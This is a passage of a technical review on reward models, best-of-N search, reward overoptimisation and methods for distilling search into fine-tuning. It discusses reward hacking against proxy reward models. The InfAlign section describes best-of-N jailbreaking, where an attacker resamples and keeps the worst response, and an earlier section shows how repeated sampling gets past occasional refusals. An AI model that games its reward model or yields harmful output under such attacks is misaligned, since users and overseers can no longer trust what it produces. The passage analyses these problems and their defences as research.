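Gao and colleagues used the 6B reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. A 1.2B GPT-3 model with SFT generated N responses to each prompt, a proxy selected one, and the gold model scored that response.

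As N grew, the gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy's own score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score for best-of-N follows

gain in gold reward = d × (α − β × d).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on data with up to 1,000 samples. They then tested it beyond that range by running best-of-60,000, and the prediction held.

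Two invented reward models show what β does. Both have α = 1:

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with 30 samples | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Highest possible gain | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Samples needed to reach it | about 150 | about 1,400 |

Cutting β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter, but reaching it takes almost ten times as many samples. The example also suggests that best-of-30 can be quite safe from reward hacking and still get close to the best result that a mediocre reward model allows.

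Both α and β changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each doubling in size brought a similar improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. With more comparisons they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot.

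Gao and colleagues also replaced the 1.2B base model with a 6B one and kept the same proxy reward model. The 6B model did better overall but gained less from selection. The KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both models. With a given reward model, then, search narrows the difference between a small model and a large one but doesn't remove it.

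The gold model's errors about people's preferences count as correct in this experiment, so it measures only the error from learning a smaller copy of that model. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, and the labels contain no noise. A real reward model, trained on inconsistent human choices, is likely to do worse.

### Search and reinforcement learning with the same proxy

The same proxies can guide training. When Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2B model with PPO, the gold score followed a slightly different curve:

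gain in gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, and its gold score began to fall at a higher divergence. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from a model that earlier steps have changed, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence is unrelated to reward, since changes in wording that don't affect quality also count towards it. Gao and colleagues conclude that equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation when the methods differ.

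Comparing best-of-N and reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores is more informative, and by that comparison they look much alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold score than best-of-N did. This is direct but narrow evidence in favour of fine-tuning, since both methods used the same flawed reward model. The ranking probably depends on the details of the setup, because the experiment used mostly default PPO settings on one kind of task, and WebGPT's human judges had favoured best-of-64 over reinforcement learning.

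The KL penalty is the usual safeguard in RLHF, but strengthening it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. It made the score level off earlier, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to their settings.

### How far more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and test it with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4B Qwen chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. It also wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they looked for the N with the highest average gold score.

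That best score grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. The fit was very close for the 0.6B proxy (R² = 0.992), but the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), and the tests could distinguish the two only for the larger proxies. Linear and square-root growth in M fitted badly. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the trend persisted with slightly more scatter.

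Returns diminish steeply under either formula. To repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a developer would need about 1.2 billion comparisons if the square-root rule continued to hold, or 150 million if the plain logarithm did.

Their theory explains the shape with a simple selection problem. Each response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the selector knows about these rewards only through the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The selector can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, for a gain of roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). A KL budget of K imposes a separate limit, and the smaller of the two applies:

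gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with log(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, N should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant preference data. Taking ten times as many samples without better data uses more compute when the number of samples is no longer what limits performance.

The bound is not specific to search. The same rule held when an approximation of the RLHF target distribution replaced best-of-N. Fine-tuning against the same reward model therefore does not overcome a shortage of preference data.

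### How much headroom selection recovers

Headroom is the gap in true quality between an average sample and the best one in the pool. A perfect selector recovers all of it and a random one recovers none. The simplest account of a reward model's errors, which Gao and colleagues discuss, is that its score equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves, a short calculation gives a convenient rule: the share of headroom recovered equals the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality among responses to the same prompt, whatever N is. The same assumption links that correlation to how many pairs the reward model ranks correctly:

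| Pairs from one pool ranked correctly | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|
| 55% | 16% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |

The table leaves out reward hacking. With errors of this kind, true quality never falls as the reward model's score rises, so the falls that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as long-tailed errors.

Measured figures for open-ended work are near the top of the table. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters built a language model for legal, tax and news work. It draws on a companion study, *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (Romano and colleagues, 2026), to compare best-of-N, beam search and several other methods on open-ended tasks with the same number of tokens. The best response in the pool improved steadily as the pool grew, but selection by a reward model recovered only about 15% of the headroom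 because its scores correlated weakly with true quality. By the rule above, such a reward model ranks about 55% of pairs from the same pool correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

Merging the candidates worked better. In this method, called Fusion, the language model reads several of its own answers and writes a new one from them. It recovered roughly 40% of the headroom. The standard setting, with three candidates and one merging call, raised scores on eight sets of tests by 1.4 to 8.8 points. When the total number of calls rose from four to eight, scores stayed flat or fell in four of the five groups of tasks examined, so merging also reaches a limit.

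Merging avoids the reward model but relies more on the language model's ability. The model used for those scores has 397 billion parameters. A small model may be less successful at merging its own drafts, since in the HelpSteer3 experiments an 8B model's answers got worse when 8B models commented on and edited them.

Results were similar for personalised writing with a 7B generator. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write headlines, answers and product explanations for particular users, with up to 64 candidates each, and measured how closely each candidate's wording overlapped with what the user had actually written. They tested four general-purpose reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all with access to the user's profile. The best of the four recovered 23% of the headroom on one dataset and under 12% on the other eight. On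 long-form questions, it never did better than a single random sample.

Part of this shortfall arises because word overlap is a noisy measure of how well a text suits a user, so the candidate that scores highest out of 64 is partly lucky. The size of this effect can be judged from Ma and colleagues' comparison of their measure, ROUGE-L, with BLEU, another measure of word overlap. Within a pool, the correlation between the two averaged between 0.38 and 0.64, depending on the dataset, and both ranked the same candidate first in only 12% to 37% of pools. By the correlation rule, a selector that always chose the candidate with the highest BLEU score would recover only about 40% to 65% of the headroom measured by ROUGE-L. Recovering 100% is therefore not a realistic target, but the reward models still fall well short of that 40% to 65%.

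These results differ from those of Ahmed and Elafifi, whose small chat models gave nearly identical answers to open-ended requests. Chen et al. and Ma et al. found that their candidate pools contained better responses, but their reward models failed to pick them out. A developer can tell the two problems apart by having people rate all the candidates for a few dozen prompts. If the best candidates are no better than the average, a better reward model will not help.

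### Scoring unfinished responses

Blockwise search, beam search and token-level guidance all need to score unfinished text. Most reward models are trained only on complete responses, so a fragment is unlike anything in their training data. It may score lower because its last sentence is cut off, or higher because a warm opening resembles the start of good answers.

Search requires an estimate of how good the finished response will be, which depends on the base model that finishes it. Even a reward model that interpreted fragments perfectly could not determine how they will end. Suppose a response to the person with the twisted ankle could begin with one of two openings. After the first, the base model writes an excellent answer (score 2) 30% of the time and a bad one (score −1) otherwise, for an average of −0.1. After the second, it writes a decent answer (score 1) 90% of the time and a vague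 one (score 0) otherwise, for an average of 0.9. The second opening is the better choice if the base model will write only one continuation.

The ranking of the two openings reverses when the search samples four continuations and reliably picks the best. The first opening now leads to an excellent answer 76% of the time and averages 1.28, while the second averages 1.0. The right score for a fragment therefore also depends on how much search will follow it. A search guided by a reward model that predicts the average ending will discard risky openings that later search could have completed well.

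A process reward model addresses the lack of training on fragments. A common way to train one works like this:

1. Take a response from the base model and cut it at several points.
2. From each cut, have the base model write several different endings.
3. Score the finished responses with an ordinary reward model, or check their final answers.
4. Train the process reward model to predict the average result for each fragment.

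The labels take a lot of compute. For a 500-token response with ten cuts and eight endings per cut, the base model writes about 20,000 tokens. Labelling 10,000 such responses with a 7B base model takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly more than the SFT run that search was supposed to avoid. Giving every fragment the score of the one response it came from takes less compute. Each label is then very noisy, but a model that minimises squared error still learns the average if it sees enough of them. With either method, the labels depend on how one base model finishes the responses, which may be why process reward models do worse on solutions from a different model.

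Training a reward model on fragments of responses helps in mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but evidence from other fields is less encouraging. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the widest comparison, tested both ordinary reward models, which output a score directly, and generative ones, which write out an assessment first. With ordinary models, scoring steps worked about as well as scoring only the complete response. With generative models, scoring steps was not competitive, while scoring complete responses gave the most consistent gains of the four approaches.

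Chen and colleagues found that, on open-ended tasks, search guided by process reward models made the candidates so similar that selection became harder. Candidates that survive early pruning share an opening, so if the early score was wrong, they all share the mistake. The harmlessness results of Quamar and colleagues are an exception, which makes sense because a model's first sentence often shows whether it will refuse.

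### When every candidate is bad

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring sample even when every sample is bad. If a base model refuses a dangerous request 5% of the time, 30 samples will contain no refusal 21% of the time, and best-of-N will then return a harmful answer. The top score doesn't show when this has happened, because scores from different prompts aren't comparable. A score of 3 can belong to a good answer on one prompt and to the least bad answer on another.

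Ma and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason to train their selector on absolute measurements of quality instead of on comparisons. But they rescaled those measurements to have the same average for every prompt, which removes the information about whether the whole pool is bad. This did no harm in their tests, because choosing within a pool requires only a ranking, but a selector that has to decide whether to answer at all needs that information. They also found that training on comparisons worked about as well.

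One solution is to add a stock refusal to the pool. Its score can be compared with the others because all the responses answer the same prompt, and the program returns the refusal if it scores higher than everything the base model wrote. The refusal takes no compute to generate and only needs to be scored once. However, if the reward model scores refusals too high, the system would refuse harmless requests. Another option is a separate safety classifier with a fixed threshold, but as with imperfect unit tests, drawing more samples makes it more likely that a bad response passes.

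### Reward models that reason before they judge

Developers have tried to improve reward models by letting them use compute at inference time as well. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text and can reason first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether reasoning helps with creative writing. Their gold model was a 32B Qwen model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. They used its labels to train judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters, some that answered immediately and others that reasoned first.

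Judges that reasoned did better on the usual test than those that did not. At every size, they agreed with the gold model more often on pairs of stories they had not seen. Training was essential to this result, and raised a 4B reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 separate verdicts raised agreement only modestly.

The order often reversed when the judges guided fine-tuning. Raychev and colleagues had language models write pairs of stories, used each judge to pick the better one, and trained the models on these choices with DPO as they went. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the language model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. With 4B judges and a 4B language model, the peaks were 961 with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge, on a scale like that of chess ratings.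 The model trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 of a model trained with a reasoning judge that had not been trained to judge. Some half-trained reasoning judges also gave better results than more accurate, fully trained ones.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm. The gold model is also a weak stand-in for readers. It matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

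Raychev and colleagues tested training rather than best-of-N. During training, the language model changes in response to the judge and can drift towards text that the judge scores inaccurately. Best-of-N always draws from the same base model, so a judge's accuracy should predict the results of search better than those of training. But that accuracy has to be measured on pairs of drafts by one model, which are much harder to tell apart than two stories by different people with clearly different numbers of votes. By the correlation rule, a judge that picked the better draft in 83% of pairs from a single pool would recover about 86% of the headroom, far more than anyone has reported for open-ended work.

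Increasing the size of the immediate judges helped even when they were already larger than the 4B language model they were training. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, and it weakens the case for small models, because the selector may need to be larger than the language model.

### What a better selector costs

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that comparisons of test-time compute rarely count the compute used to select a response. The next table includes it for 30 samples from a 7B model, with 500-token responses. The pairwise judge finds a winner by knockout in 29 comparisons, reading each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first response. One answer from a 405B model takes 810 GFLOPs per token position.

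| Selector | Scoring (GFLOPs per position) | Total with generation |
|---|---|---|
| 14B reward model | 840 | 1,260 |
| 70B reward model | 4,200 | 4,620 |
| 4B pairwise judge | 928 | 1,348 |
| 4B pairwise judge, 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict | 1,392 | 1,812 |

All four use more compute than the large model. A developer could, and often should, take fewer samples and use the saved compute for a better selector. By the correlation rule, a selector with a correlation of 0.6 and 4 samples gains as much as one with a correlation of 0.3 and 30 samples. With the 70B reward model, those 4 samples would take 616 GFLOPs per position, which is again less than the 405B model takes. A developer would have to test the 70B reward model on a given task to find out whether it reaches such a correlation there.

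These problems do not arise when a task has a reliable check that takes little compute. Yang, Li and colleagues reran the selection step on saved pools of programs. Choosing programs by running them on the examples in the problem statement raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 453 out of 500 and cut the cost of model calls by 12% to 49%. Submitting one of the available programs whenever the judging step failed recovered 61 submissions at no extra cost, so much of the loss came from the selector failing outright rather than ranking programs badly.

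Ma and colleagues made selection take almost no extra compute without such a check. While writing a response, the base model computes, for each token, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Their selector is a small network of 1 to 30 million parameters that takes as input these numbers for the prompt, the user's profile and the finished response, so no second language model has to process the text. Scoring took about a ten-thousandth of the time it took with an 8B reward model. That 8B model used about as much compute as generating the pool, as the FLOP rule predicts.

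The small selector beat all four general-purpose reward models on all nine datasets, and it kept improving up to 64 samples while they levelled off or declined. Changing its size from 1 to 30 million parameters barely affected its performance. With this selector, best-of-30 from a 7B model would keep its full advantage in FLOPs over the 405B model. However, the developer needs access to the base model's internal numbers, which paid services usually don't provide.

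### Reducing the damage from errors

The simplest remedy is to take fewer samples. The analyses by Huang and colleagues and the turnover formula of Yano and colleagues imply that there is a best N, and the curve from Gao and colleagues gives developers a practical way to estimate it. They can have people, or a much better judge, score the selected responses at a few values of N, then fit α and β and read off the peak. Using that N prevents a decline but cannot raise the peak, and it applies one N to all prompts although the best value varies among them.

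Averaging several reward models can raise the peak, provided they make different mistakes. If each model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the average of four models with independent errors has a correlation of 0.53. If half of the error variance is common to all four, the correlation reaches only 0.37, and even an unlimited number of models could not raise it above 0.41. Reward models trained on similar preference data probably have much of their error in common, such as a bias towards length. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles and pessimistic scoring as methods that can lessen overoptimisation. However, scoring with four reward models takes four times as much compute as scoring with one.

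The largest measured improvement came from training the selector on the kind of candidates it will choose between. Ma and colleagues sampled 64 candidates per training prompt from the same 7B model that would generate the responses in use, and scored each against the user's own text. The candidates were all fluent and on topic, so the selector had to learn finer distinctions than it would from general preference data. When they trained one of the 8B reward models on the same candidates, it overtook their 30-million-parameter selector on all nine datasets. The smaller selector achieved between 45% and 94% of the 8B model's gain, depending on the dataset.

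Both selectors had an advantage because they learned to predict ROUGE-L, the measure used in the main tests. The small selector also beat the general-purpose reward models by BLEU on every dataset, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of ROUGE-L. But BLEU, like ROUGE-L, counts shared words, and Ma and colleagues leave a study with human readers to future work.

Training a selector for each task also weakens one of the main arguments for search, that a developer can use a ready-made reward model and skip training. The small selector takes very little compute to train, but it needs examples of what each kind of user wants, and a developer could use the same examples to fine-tune the 7B model. Ma and colleagues compare their selector with other selectors, not with a generator fine-tuned on the same texts. Their results therefore show that a better selector finds responses the base model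 can already write, but not that search works better than fine-tuning the model to write them every time.

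## How developers combine search and fine-tuning

Finished systems usually use both search and fine-tuning. WebGPT picked the best of 64 answers from a model already trained with SFT, and the tree search in DARWIN worked best on models that already had preference training. Developers can also search first and train the model on what the search finds, so that later answers need only one sample, or they can train the model specifically for a search they plan to run afterwards.

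### Training on the best samples

The simplest way to train on search results is rejection sampling:

1. The current model writes several responses to each of many prompts.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The developer keeps the best response to each prompt and discards the rest.
4. SFT trains the model on the responses that remain. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model.

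Meta used a version of this for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open chat models. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), Meta drew best-of-N samples during each round of fine-tuning and updated the model on them. Developers have since trained models on more elaborate searches. In 2025, STAIR trained an 8B model on its own search trees, and the HelpSteer3 project trained another 8B model on answers from a 70B search system.

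The HelpSteer3 model was trained to imitate a much better system. Gui and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a model learns only from its own best samples. They had an SFT-trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model write eight responses to each prompt from HH-RLHF and the Reddit summarisation data, then used a public reward model to pick the best and the worst. Ordinary best-of-8 sampling should beat a single sample from the same model 8/9 (88.9%) of the time. SFT on the best responses improved the model only marginally.

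With unlimited data, SFT on the winners would reproduce the best-of-8 distribution exactly. With a realistic amount it learns slowly, partly because it throws away seven of every eight responses. Gui and colleagues therefore also used the worst response. For best-of-N, they calculated how much more the probability of the best response should rise than that of the worst. On average, the difference in log-probability should grow by

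(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

which is about 18 for N = 8. This figure depends only on N, so there is no penalty strength to tune. Training on the gap alone has a loophole, though. The model can widen the gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls further, and in practice this shifted probability towards very long responses. Adding SFT on the winners closed the loophole, because it keeps their probability high.

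The combined method, BoNBoN, beat the starting model in about 85% of comparisons while using only one sample per query. A model no better than the original would win 50%, so BoNBoN kept roughly 90% of the gain from best-of-8. Training with DPO or a similar method could produce a comparable win rate, but it made responses nearly twice as long. Training on the model's own samples also worked better than training on the datasets' original responses.

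The reward model that picked the training examples also judged the results, so the 90% figure measures how well the model learned that reward model's preferences, including its mistakes. In the ankle example, a model that perfectly distilled best-of-4 would give the answer with the made-up statistic 34% of the time, up from 10%.

Distillation moves the compute for search from every query into training. By the FLOP rule, sampling eight 500-token responses to each of 100,000 prompts from a 7B model, then training on the best and worst response to each prompt, takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, excluding scoring. Best-of-8 would use that much extra compute after around 230,000 queries.

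### Distilling best-of-2 repeatedly

In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind developed a similar method. They first show that best-of-N is the exact solution to an RLHF problem. If responses almost never repeat, the reward in that problem is the logarithm of a response's percentile among the base model's responses. The KL penalty has strength β = 1/(N − 1), so a larger N acts like a weaker penalty.

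Because this reward is logarithmic, moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises the reward by 3.9, while moving it from the 50th to the 99th adds only 0.7. Training on it therefore mostly removes bad responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, along with the reward's dependence only on ranks, makes the method harder to hack than standard RLHF.

Choosing N is awkward, since a large N requires many samples and eventually leads to overoptimisation. BOND avoids fixing it in advance by using a simple identity: the best of two samples from a best-of-2 distribution has the same distribution as the best of four from the original. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, keeps a second copy of the model, called the anchor, which slowly follows the model in training. For each prompt it does the following:

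1. The anchor writes two responses and the current model writes one.
2. SFT moves the current model towards the better of the anchor's two.
3. If the current model's own response scores below both of the anchor's, reinforcement learning gives it a penalty of log 16, about 2.8. Otherwise there is no penalty.

The number 16 is chosen so that a median response's average reward matches the ideal reward, which is the logarithm of the response's percentile. A median response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of log 16, or log 2. The SFT step encourages the model to cover everything best-of-2 might return, while the penalty pushes it away from text that best-of-2 would rarely return. On a news summarisation task, training with both brought the model close to the best-of-N distribution by either measure, while training with only one did well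 on only one measure. A related method, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, has a counterpart to the penalty but not to the SFT step.

On the same task, the reward levelled off when Sessa and colleagues distilled a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising when they repeated the process with a moving anchor. With Gemma 7B, one of Google's small open models, J-BOND gave more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, at any of four penalty strengths. These comparisons use the same reward as training, so part of the rise could be overoptimisation, which repetition can make worse. In the ankle example, four perfect rounds of best-of-2 would raise the share of answers containing the made-up statistic from 10% to 81%.

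Google used J-BOND in released models, including the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7B version did better than Mistral's 7B chat model on both safety and instruction following. Unlike most developers' reports, theirs covers safety, but the two models also differ in pretraining and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

The identity behind BOND is also a good reason to keep searching after training. If a model had learned best-of-8 perfectly, picking the best of four samples from it would match best-of-32 from the original model while generating an eighth as many responses per query. Real training falls short of this because fine-tuned models often produce less varied responses as well as fewer bad ones, as Ahmed and Elafifi's small chat models seem to have done.

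### Training for best-of-N

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, start from that mismatch. Standard RLHF rewards a model for the average quality of a single response, which can be the wrong goal if a selector will later choose among several. Take two invented models. A steady one always writes a response at the 70th percentile of the base model's range, and a variable one writes at the 95th half the time and at the 20th otherwise. Their average percentiles are:

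| | One sample | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Variable model | 57.5 | 90 | 25 |

RLHF prefers the steady model, although the variable one is much better with best-of-4.

InfAlign corrects this by changing the reward. It first draws 100 responses to each training prompt from the base model and replaces every reward score with its percentile among them. Unlike raw scores, percentiles can be compared between prompts as measures of rank. It then transforms the percentile u to suit the planned search. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues used e^(10u). Under this reward, improving a response from the 90th percentile to the 99th is worth 1.5 times as much as improving one from the 50th to the 90th. Under BOND's logarithm, the first improvement is worth only a sixth as much as the second. Ordinary RLHF then trains the model on the transformed reward.

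For any given search procedure, there is provably a transformed reward that makes RLHF reach the best distribution, though finding it is generally impractical. Best-of-N is an easy case because it depends only on how responses rank by reward. A transformation therefore has the same effect on win rate and KL divergence for every base model and reward model, so researchers can compare transformations on a toy problem before training anything.

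Experiments with PaLM 2 compared best-of-4 answers from the trained model with best-of-4 answers from the base model. InfAlign's win rate was up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries than that of the best other method tested, a group that included BoNBoN and BOND. A separate, larger reward model judged the answers, which is better than using the training reward, but it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. The transformation chosen for four samples also beat the other methods with 2 and 32 samples, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact number of samples in advance.

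The last column of the table matters for safety because someone trying to get a harmful answer can ask many times and keep the worst response, a tactic known as best-of-N jailbreaking. A model trained to produce occasional excellent answers at the risk of more bad ones may be easier to exploit this way, particularly if its weights are public and an attacker can leave out the selector. InfAlign can instead train a model for this attack by using a reward that rises steeply at the bottom of the range. On harmlessness, this raised the win rate for the worst of several samples by up to 5% over the best rival method. A developer who wants both good selected answers and protection from repeated attacks has to compromise between the two rewards.

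### Weighting examples by their use to the search

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, adjust how strongly each example changes the model. Suppose a problem counts as solved if any of N answers is right. When the model already gives the right answer with probability p, their method multiplies the ordinary SFT update by

N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With N = 64, the multiplier is 0.97 for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries, 0.72 for one it solves once in 100, and 0.008 for one it solves once in 10. The model will almost certainly solve the last problem within 64 attempts anyway, so further training on it would be wasted, but ordinary SFT would keep pushing the model towards certainty on it. Calculating the multipliers adds almost no compute to training, since the model already calculates p.

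Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this by training a 7B Mistral chat model on competition mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 64 samples rose from 59.8% with ordinary SFT to 67.6%, while accuracy with one sample fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise is probably real, but the fall could be due to chance.

The 67.6% figure requires a perfect selector. Training and testing for majority voting, which a user could run in practice, produced gains of only 1.0 to 2.3 points at the intended number of samples, about the size of the standard error.

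For best-of-N with reinforcement learning, the multiplier is N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of responses that score lower. With N = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 for a response at the 99th percentile and 0.06 for a median response. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this version only on a model that generates proteins. In one task, the model had to generate a protein whose tendency to repel water balanced that of a given protein. Training for best-of-4 lowered the average reward of a single sample from 7.26 to 5.82 but raised the best of four from 8.02 to 9.05.

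A program can compute that reward exactly, so the highest-scoring protein is the best one. With a learned reward model, the same weights would concentrate training on the responses most likely to have been selected because of the reward model's errors. The protein results therefore show that the weighting works when the reward correctly identifies the best candidate, but its effect on preference training is unknown.

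### Parallel sampling in released models

Developers of large commercial models have also reported results with search. In a 2025 announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, Anthropic said its researchers were experimenting with parallel sampling on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sampled several independent lines of reasoning and chose among them by taking a majority vote, having a second copy of Claude check the work, or using a learned scoring function. The last method is best-of-N with a reward model.

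Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later that year, fixed 77.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without parallel sampling, averaged over ten trials, and 82% with it. The benchmark is a set of 500 real software bugs, and a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. According to R&D World, the model made multiple attempts in parallel, the system discarded those that broke tests visible to it, and an internal scoring model picked one of the rest.

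The difference is about 24 bugs, or a fifth of those the model had failed to fix. This is good evidence that search can still help a strong model after extensive training. It doesn't isolate the scoring model's contribution, because the visible tests did part of the selecting and Anthropic describes the high-compute setup as more complex. Anthropic also doesn't specify how many "multiple" means in this description, so the compute used for each additional fix can't be calculated from it.

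OpenAI's results for o1, from 2024, do include the number of samples. *Reasoning & test-time compute*, a textbook chapter, gives these scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems:

| Method | Samples per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 74% |
| Most common answer | 64 | 83% |
| Re-ranking the answers | 1,000 | 93% |

These gains come on top of o1's reasoning training, but going from 74% to 93% requires 1,000 times as much generation. That might be worthwhile for a research problem but hardly for an ordinary chat reply. Letting one answer run longer takes less computation, but Balachandran and colleagues found that unusually long answers can be a sign that a model is struggling.

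Scores from different developers are harder to compare than two scores for one model. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that scored 75% on 477 tasks would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23. That drop is nearly as large as the gain Anthropic got from parallel sampling. The real effect is probably smaller, since Epoch's exclusion of 16 problematic tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

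These reports also describe test settings, which may differ from what users get. They measure capability on tasks where the selector can use tests or count matching final answers, so they aren't evidence about alignment. When neither was possible, Thomson Reuters got better results by merging drafts than by choosing one.
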